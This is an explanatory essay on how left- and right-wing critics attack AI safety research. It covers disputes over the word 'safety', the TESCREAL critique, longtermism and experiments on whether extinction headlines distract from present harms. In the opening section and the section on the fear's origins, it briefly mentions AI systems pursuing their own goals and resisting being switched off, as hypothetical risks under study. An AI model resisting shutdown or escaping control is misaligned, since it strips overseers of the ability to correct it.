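# AI safety under attack from left and right: does the position weaken a field or protect it?

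## What is AI safety, and who attacks it from the left and the right?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes experiments on existing models, theory about how more capable ones might behave, and proposals for laws, audits and treaties. Political critics mostly attack the work on catastrophic and existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual fear is that AI systems more capable than people will pursue their own goals and people will be unable to stop them.

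Critics on the political left and right attack this work for conflicting reasons. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, thinks the field does too little about bias and similar harms. She objects that the focus on extinction neglects people whom AI systems already harm, among them low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. In an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the others do not matter until then. *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, an essay in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, argues that the field does far too much about such harms. Its writer claims that the safety rules of Anthropic, the company behind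 the chatbot Claude, exist to stop users from questioning progressive opinion on gender, climate policy or elections. The writer supports this with a few sample prompts that readers can try, but reports no systematic test.

Critics on both sides accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means that an industry steers the rules that govern it towards its own benefit. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's friendly profile, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, used the same phrase about the heads of the large AI companies in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), an interview of 1 October. The conservative radio host Erick Erickson also used it in *The Resurgent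 Doomers*, where he argues that Anthropic wants Washington to freeze its competitors in place before Meta's open-source models catch up. Gebru and Sacks differ on the remedy. Gebru wants existing law to make the companies liable and distrusts their offers to police themselves. Sacks thinks the companies should carry the responsibility, and he mocks a proposed federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the American licensing offices notorious for their queues.

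In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answers the charge of corporate capture. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He adds that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. These are strong points about motive, but they do not address the effects of the warnings. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between the field and its left-wing critics, argues that talk of extinction helps AI companies recruit, raise money and shape regulation, whatever the speaker intends.

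### One word for several fields

People confuse AI safety with two related kinds of work. AI ethics deals with the harms of AI in use, such as bias, surveillance, poor labour conditions and environmental damage. Content moderation is the rules, filters and staff that a platform uses to decide what its users may post, or that an AI company uses to decide what text and images its model may produce. Social media companies call the departments that do this "trust and safety".

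Engineers had a fairly settled meaning for "safety" before the dispute over AI. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from that meaning, under which a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. It then traces how the concept has grown in two directions, using terms from the psychologist Nick Haslam. Horizontal creep adds new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction. By this account, extinction is as new to the engineering concept as bias is. Vertical creep lowers the threshold for harm, so that anxiety or dependence on a chatbot counts alongside physical injury.

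Within AI, by contrast, the people worried about extinction had the phrase first. The Real Artificial Intelligence's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, dates its adoption to about 2015. On this account, these researchers deliberately broadened the phrase to cover problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes, because the wider subject looked more respectable. The example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. It defines the problem as harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world systems, a definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *What Is AI Safety?* and that does not mention extinction. Some of the same community later popularised "AI existential safety" to restore the original focus.

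Albergotti (2024) writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that scholars of algorithmic bias saw themselves for most of that decade as working in an entirely separate field. ChatGPT changed this because companies that had trained models on most of the internet needed to limit lies, slurs and dangerous instructions, and they described the filters they added, or "guardrails", as safety measures. Governments were widening the term in the same period. The British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit sorted AI risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and it counted bias and disruption to labour markets as societal harms. During the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked rhetorically whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures faces something "existential for her".

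As a result, law and policy used the word "safety" for different aims. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill. The Blueprint approached safety through audits, limits on data use and protection against discrimination, while SB 1047 addressed models that could cause mass casualties or very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other.

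Participants disagree about who broadened the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone, told Albergotti he guessed that people who work on bias were broadening every term for anti-extinction work in order to kill it. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House blueprint, said the term had always covered many harms and the British institute had tried to narrow it. The recollections in The Real Artificial Intelligence fit neither account, because they describe the extinction camp doing some of the first broadening. They are one participant's memory, but the 2016 definition supports them on this point.

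Each attack therefore has some basis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would probably define their field as the reduction of any harm from AI, but argue that in practice the field often treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Whittaker makes a similar complaint. The right bases its complaint on the guardrails. When Google's Gemini model produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, conservatives took this as proof that "safety" meant political correctness. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, Elon Musk led an effort to make the word mean the removal of such limits. Sacks goes further by combining the two senses of the word. When AI companies were discussing in September 2026 whether to give independent evaluators inside access, Sacks (2026), in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, called the plan a return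 of the teams that he says censored conservatives on social media.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *public facing censorship is safety theater* complained that calling content filters "AI safety" badly damages the reputation of people working on extinction risk. Another participant was unconvinced, because the conflict with AI ethics was long-standing and went well beyond any one filter.

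Critics on each side also tend to group AI safety with their other opponents. Pirate Wires, a newsletter of the technology right, published *robots are racist* (2023), which puts AI ethicists and Yudkowsky's followers into one "army of critics". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (autumn 2026) groups those who warn of doom with the industry's promoters, since both proclaim the awesome power of the technology. Some researchers in between would like to be friends with both sides, as the former institute director puts it.

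### The camps in autumn 2026

The dispute became much more heated in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a Texas Public Radio guide to the factions published that month, shows that they align poorly with the two American parties. Five of these factions matter most here.

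AI ethics scholars are the main source of criticism from the left. Gebru, Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender argue that attention belongs on the harms AI is doing now, and some of them say that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Gil Duran, a writer critical of Silicon Valley, interviewed Gebru in November 2026 and asks in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. Bender complains that journalists credulously treat people from the industry as the experts, whether they promise paradise or ruin, and label everyone else a sceptic. Some in this camp are allies of AI safety. Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in *Science* in 2023 that making advanced AI safe means protecting human rights and democracy "too". They were claiming a share of the field and did not call for closing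 it.

The socialist and labour left starts from concerns about corporate power and work, and it is more divided. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate pause in AI development until scientists have set clear safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in all domains) and a treaty with China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares led Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, to take extinction seriously. But three days before the left-wing site Truthout republished Gebru's interview, it ran an opinion piece by Talia Ringer on company leaders who use fear to lobby for rules that suit them.

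The technology right, which includes Sacks and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants fast development, light regulation and American dominance over China. Andreessen and Horowitz founded Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In May 2025 Sacks said that loss of control was a legitimate worry but that companies were hyping it beyond any evidence. By September 2026 he was calling the fear "a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Musk shares Sacks's dislike of guardrails on speech but broke with him on the pace of development. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown, Musk wrote "Dario is right", while President Trump rejected new controls, as The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for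 slower AI development worldwide* reports.

Populists on the right worry about jobs, children, religion and the political power of technology companies. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, appeared with Sanders at a Washington conference in September 2026 to demand limits on AI. He wants slower development and a national regulator, but unlike Sanders, who would sign a treaty with China, he would cut China off from American AI altogether. Other conservatives share this suspicion of Silicon Valley but reject any new authority. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* charges that every faction of AI safety wants to take power from ordinary people and give it to a central body.

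AI safety groups include research organisations, campaigners and their donors. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its money and increasingly spends it on reducing existential risk. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* observes that effective altruists and people with similar ideas are common both among those who build AI and among those who warn about it. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack this overlap under the acronym TESCREAL. The groups also quarrel with each other. According to a hostile account in The Dossier, the leaders of several groups signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" that autumn, which accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions, an accusation Gebru could largely agree with.

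### Left-coded and right-coded arguments

An argument is left-coded when most of the people who make it and find it appealing are on the left, and right-coded when most are on the right. The labels don't indicate how a given person votes, and people freely use the other side's arguments. The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harm is left-coded, but The Dossier's essay on thought control also calls the runaway-machine scenario "largely a distraction", though it sees censorship rather than bias as the neglected danger. Both sides have used the regulatory capture argument so often that it is no longer coded either way.

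Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, objects on technical grounds rather than from the left or the right. In 2024, when he was a Meta executive, he wrote that before anyone worried about controlling systems much smarter than humans, someone should have the beginning of a design for one smarter than a house cat. His objection is about how far off the danger is, and someone who accepts it may care a great deal about bias, about free speech, or about neither.

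Many of the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation described the warnings as a left-wing or globalist campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting that description, though the signs he cites suggest an industry push without proving one. Voters had not divided along these political lines. Polling by the Democratic analyst David Shor, which Mowshowitz reproduces, found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI. The same polling ranked the issue only 22nd of 39 in importance, so those opinions may not be firm.

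### Four yardsticks

A field is weakened when it loses money, institutions, control over its research questions or influence on policy, compared with what it could otherwise have expected. It is protected when it keeps them even though it could have expected to lose them. Hostile articles alone do not show that a field has suffered. These effects are worth examining because, according to Fearnley and Habli, a field's boundaries affect which risks get priority, where funding goes, whose expertise counts and what kinds of regulation governments pursue.

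| Yardstick | What it covers | Sign of weakening | Sign of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Public budgets, private grants, company spending | A legislature or donor cuts this field and spares its neighbours | Funding survives a hostile government or a general cut |
| Institutions | Institutes, government offices, university posts | An office closes or loses part of its remit | The office keeps its staff and remit under attack |
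| Choice of questions | The topics that researchers take up, and the names they use for them | Researchers drop or disguise a topic to avoid trouble | Researchers go on publishing on the contested topic |
| Influence on policy | Testimony, advice, standards, legislation | Lawmakers stop consulting the field or bar the use of its findings | Lawmakers of opposing parties keep seeking its advice |

The yardsticks can give different results for the same event. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institution survived, which counts as protection, but the new name doesn't show whether its researchers still choose the same questions.

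The comparison with what a field "could otherwise have expected" is the hardest part. Interest in AI has grown so fast since 2022 that budgets for almost any work on the subject might have risen with or without the attacks. A larger budget for AI safety is therefore weak evidence of protection unless we also know how neighbouring fields fared over the same years and how the safety budget was changing before the attacks began.

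## What does the TESCREAL critique claim, and does it hold?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the most detailed left-coded case against AI safety in *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could handle almost any intellectual task, because seven related ideologies made it look like the obvious next step for humanity. They also blame these ideologies for the fear that AGI will wipe humanity out, and therefore for much of AI safety.

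The acronym dates from 2023, when Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the left-wing site Truthdig, according to the introduction to the site's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion between the two. Torres had worked as a longtermist philosopher before turning against the movement. The letters roughly follow the order in which the ideologies appeared. The definitions below mostly follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains the paper to general readers.

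| Ideology | What its adherents hold | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds and become "posthuman" | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; a movement formed in the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and vitality can grow without limit through technology and free markets | Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 |
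| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass humans and cause a rupture in history | Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word in 1991 |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, with the help of probability theory | Eliezer Yudkowsky launched the blog LessWrong in 2009 |
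| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can | The Centre for Effective Altruism formed in Oxford in 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter more than almost anything that happens today | The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill published a systematic defence in 2019 |

Defenders would dispute the last row. Ozy Brennan's Asterisk essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines longtermism as the belief that effects on the long-term future are one of the most important considerations in ethics. Only the stronger version, that they are the most important consideration, could justify neglecting people alive now.

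### The reasons for bundling

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, lists four features that they say the seven ideologies share: a common history with overlapping membership, a near-religious belief in both paradise and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry.

The overlap in membership is the easiest of these to check. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2003 he estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, a calculation at the root of longtermism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian. He founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nine years before he launched LessWrong. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams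 and Nightmares*, Torres compares the seven movements to suburbs that have sprawled into each other, with no clear borders.

The claimed descent from eugenics is more contentious. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979. The main link to transhumanism is Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years after writing his essay on transhumanism. Gebru and Torres describe modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals, rather than the state, choose to enhance themselves or their children.

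The critics also cite attitudes toward race and intelligence. In 1996, leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list. Bostrom wrote on the same list that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and Torres says Bostrom's later apology withdrew the slur he had used but not the claim. In 2002, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, among the existential risks. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a system for scoring people that, according to the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, deducted points for an average IQ.

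These examples show that influential people in several of the seven groups held or tolerated such views, but they are weaker evidence of a single line of descent. The Extropians, who wanted free individuals and markets to steer the future, and the effective altruists, who began with global poverty, came between Huxley and an AI safety researcher in 2026. People dropped and added beliefs at every stage, and they dropped state coercion, the cruellest part of the old eugenics. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as eugenics, so even on Torres's account it does not descend from Galton alone.

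### Ideology and the money behind AGI

Gebru and Torres next argue that the seven ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and they cite its funding as evidence. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis won Thiel's investment at Thiel's mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also backed the company early. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, added $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud.

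This is good evidence about who founded and first funded these laboratories, but it explains less about the much larger sums that followed. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google expect AGI research to make them money, but considers the ideologies "no less integral" to the race. The two motives are hard to separate, because an investor who cares only about profit and one who wants a posthuman future would buy the same shares.

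The ambition is also older than most of the bundle. The 1955 proposal that launched AI as a field already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought, more than thirty years before the Extropy Institute existed. Gebru and Torres reply that grand promises later embarrassed AI researchers so badly that many avoided the term "AI" for decades, and that Goertzel, a cosmist, helped revive the ambition in 2007 with the first book on "artificial general intelligence". On this reading, the bundle kept an unfashionable goal alive until computers were fast enough to make it look practical. This plausibly explains how the race began, but it is a more modest claim than that the ideologies still drive it.

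Gebru and Torres concede that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. Brennan notes that many people working on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. The claim therefore has to be about the people who set the goals and fund the work.

### Testing a machine with no set job

The critique next argues from engineering practice. Before engineers can call a product safe, they specify what it should do and under what conditions, then test it under those conditions. The builders of AGI have given no such specification. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe an algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can use standard principles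 to evaluate systems with specific applications, but not an undefined system like AGI.

Gebru and Torres apply the argument to products that already exist. In 2022, Meta advertised its Galactica model for tasks including summarising academic papers and solving mathematical problems. The public demonstration lasted three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism. Gebru and Torres argue that a company that advertises a tool for everything cannot know which failures to look for.

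A reader could reject all of the critique's claims about Galton, Huxley and eugenics and still accept that a product without a defined purpose is hard to certify. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers pursue more specific engineering goals, largely because they cannot agree on what AGI is.

The argument goes too far if it means that no useful test is possible. A tester can check whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent without listing everything else the model might do. Such a test can find a danger, but passing it does not show that the model is free of others, so the argument still counts against any general certificate of safety.

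The argument also does little to undermine people who fear extinction, since many of them believe something very close to it. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not kill everyone, and he wants an indefinite pause in research. Torres, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium that might be permanent. The argument applies most strongly to companies that promise to build "safe AGI". In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres accuse these companies of describing themselves as AI safety organisations while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability", and an AI safety researcher who wants the companies to stop could agree.

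### One movement or several?

Torres places opinions about AGI on a single line, from "doomers" such as Yudkowsky to "accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls building AI a moral obligation. In between are groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Torres counts them all as one movement because they all expect advanced technology to bring a magnificent future, though they differ over how dangerous it will be to get there. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, likewise presents effective altruism and "effective accelerationism", whose followers oppose any slowing of AI, as almost the same vision.

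Brennan grants part of this, arguing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can only have their quarrel because both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to decide the future, and that intelligent beings descended from us can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both accept elections and the right to criticise rulers. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of predictions about AGI, independently supports the point. It finds that experts who disagree about when AGI will come, and whether it will be a blessing, share assumptions about technological progress that it traces to Singularitarianism. This finding ties the two camps to one of the seven ideologies, but it isn't evidence of a link to eugenics.

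Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can accept the argument about AI risk without accepting transhumanism. Torres's shifting definition makes the confusion easy. Early in the Truthdig essay, a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later it is anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. A person who gives to malaria charities through effective altruism and reads LessWrong meets the later definition without holding any opinion about posthumans. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he has never met a cosmist but is apparently in cahoots with them, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, which copies Wikipedia's article on the term.

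In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh defend a left-wing futurism and call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that forces together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank. In *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, the two discussed their objections to the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

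Calling the paper a "conspiracy theory" is too strong. Gebru and Torres rely on published writings, public donations and openly stated beliefs, and they allege no secret plan. The charge has more basis in Torres's popular writing, where the Truthdig essay ends by warning that these ideologies have "infiltrated the highest echelons of power". Torres answers the charge of lumping by saying that although many members hold milder views, the most influential figures often champion the most radical ones. This is a reason to examine the leaders closely, but it is weak evidence of what the other members believe.

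The TESCREAL grouping works better as intellectual history than as a guide to politics. Belonging to it does not predict whether someone wants AI companies to slow down, which is the question lawmakers have to settle. Andreessen's political fund fights regulation, while Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a halt by treaty. A critic who opposes both men still has to say which of them is closer to right about regulation.

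### Where the fear came from

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a survey of the dispute, reports that some AI ethics researchers trace all concern about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to eugenics. It also reports that some think these origins undermine the concern's moral and intellectual legitimacy.

The critique's appeal to eugenic origins fails as an argument about whether the danger is real. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which scientists who loathe eugenics use every day because anyone can check that they work. Experiments can likewise provide evidence on whether an AI system would resist its owners' attempts to switch it off, whatever the first people to ask that question believed about race or IQ. The same kind of argument can also be used against the critics.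 *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Torres and Gebru's attacks on millenarian thinking themselves echo theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century.

The origins of a belief matter more when people rely on expert opinion. Few readers can assess the technical arguments, so they ask how many experts are worried. If those experts absorbed the worry from the same few books and mailing lists, a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand who reached it separately. Gebru and Torres's history is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the number of worried experts, though it doesn't show how much less.

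An idea's origins can also shape its definition. Existential risk includes permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, and what counts as such a loss depends on what future one hoped for. Bostrom included dysgenic pressures, which shows how many unstated assumptions a definition can contain. Researchers who study only extinction, or AI systems seizing control, avoid most of this difficulty.

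Torres's most serious ethical objection is to longtermist arithmetic. Torres quotes an example from Bostrom that assumes a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² lives, or 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is then worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom claims only 10²⁰, which is already more than ten billion times the present population. Torres argues that this reasoning could justify neglecting or harming people now alive.

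Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers usually treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that people who work on AI risk think the danger is near and fairly likely. A 10% chance of extinction would mean 800 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people now living, which is alarming even without counting future generations.

But Brennan overstates the case in saying that the dispute is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the expected toll among living people falls to 8,000, fewer than many ordinary diseases kill each year. Someone who still ranked AI first at those odds would be relying on the value of future lives. The more likely AI safety researchers think the catastrophe is, therefore, the less their case depends on longtermism.

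### Who the label fits

The TESCREAL bundle describes the founders and funders of AI safety fairly well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did much to create the field. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin have funded it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity within effective altruism, ranks technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its list of causes. Most of these connections involve rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the last three ideologies in the acronym, and Torres acknowledges that Extropianism is mostly defunct.

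The label is much less informative about the people who now work on AI safety. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, none of which shows how many researchers are transhumanists. Lists of connections can also mislead. Globaia records a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, under Musk's company xAI because the charity's director advises xAI. Many politicians who now demand limits on AI, such as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, have no evident tie to any of the seven ideologies.

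Meanwhile writers have increasingly used the term for the technology right. As early as 2023, Dave Troy described TESCREAL in The Washington Spectator as the set of "weird ideologies" behind Silicon Valley's rightward turn, and Andreessen for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Ethan Zuckerman, though, used the term in its older sense in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, to explain both the doomers and the accelerationists. By January 2025, Jaiswal's list of billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies or their vision of the future included Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Altman. Musk then joined the second Trump administration to lead its cost-cutting drive. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes a closely related current, "up wing" thought, which seeks to escape political conflict through radical technology, and finds it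 highly influential in the largest technology companies and the American government.

This use weakens the term as an objection to AI safety in particular. In 2023 a critic could call someone a TESCREAList and mean, roughly, that the person worried about extinction and neglected the poor. Applied to the Trump administration, the word covers officials who reject new controls on AI and mock the proposed testing body. The association may still harm AI safety among readers on the left, who dislike Musk and Thiel for other reasons and may assume that anyone under the same label shares their politics. But those readers cannot infer a person's position on regulation from the label, since Jaiswal's list includes both Musk, who has endorsed a slowdown, and Andreessen, who opposes one.

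## Does attention to extinction risk distract from present harms?

Critics can object to talk of extinction without appealing to the history of eugenics and transhumanism. They can make the distraction claim, which is that attention to existential risk takes concern, money or regulation away from the harms AI already causes. This claim spread in mid-2023. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it.

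The editors of *Nature* replied within a month under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two worries in the editorial, that doomsday talk speeds up a race between nations and that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of rules. The editors also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", a passage quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to the editorial.

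Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute DAIR, and Emily Bender made the case at more length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They argue that company laboratories publish pseudoscience that misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They cite a Microsoft Research paper that claims to find "intelligence" in OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI's own technical reports on that model, whose claims outsiders cannot test because the company keeps the training data secret. They also complain that in the summer of 2023 AI executives made President Biden toothless voluntary commitments to curb "the most significant sources of AI risks", which they read as a hint at the apocalypse. Their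 case rests on their judgement that language models produce fluent text without understanding or reasoning, so that a machine escaping control is a fantasy and attention to it is wasted. Someone who thinks the danger is real could accept everything they write about wrongful arrests and still want regulators to look at both present harms and extinction risk.

Other critics add that companies spread the fear deliberately, as publicity. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts from the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small and makes the builders look like the only people who can control the machines. He notes that several executives signed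 the March 2023 call for a moratorium on training new models and that none of them stopped training. This shows that they did not act on the warning, but not that they gave it to escape regulation, because a company that fears both the technology and its rivals would also carry on.

Critics were still making the publicity argument in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC such warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". According to a summary of the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders answer that they are warning about an inevitable future and that safety is a priority both now and later. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) is milder and treats commercial purpose as one possible source of misleading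 stories about AI, along with misunderstanding of the technology.

The motives behind extinction talk are hard to prove, but its effects are easier to check. If the distraction claim is right, we should expect people who hear about extinction to worry less about present harms, journalists and politicians to spend less time on those harms, and donors and legislators to provide less money and weaker rules to address them.

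### What headlines do to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether existential risk narratives reduce people's concern about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, recruited in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before they collected any data.

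The participants were in four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text under each, about AI as a catastrophic threat, present problems such as bias, or benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone or slant. All participants then rated AI's existential harms, immediate harms and benefits.

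The table below shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines, with P values in brackets. A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few would pass that test by luck. The P values below are adjusted upward to allow for this.

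| Rating (scale) | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
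| The same (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which dropped by 0.42 points out of ten and just missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051).

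Study 3 did not replicate that result. It found a small rise of 0.11, and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as the one in Study 2 lies well outside that range. But Study 3 had no British participants, and it asked each person to rate every statement in a category, whereas Study 2 asked them to rate one chosen at random. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, more than sampling error usually produces, so the country or the questions may have made a difference. Repeating Study 2 in Britain would be an inexpensive way to find out.

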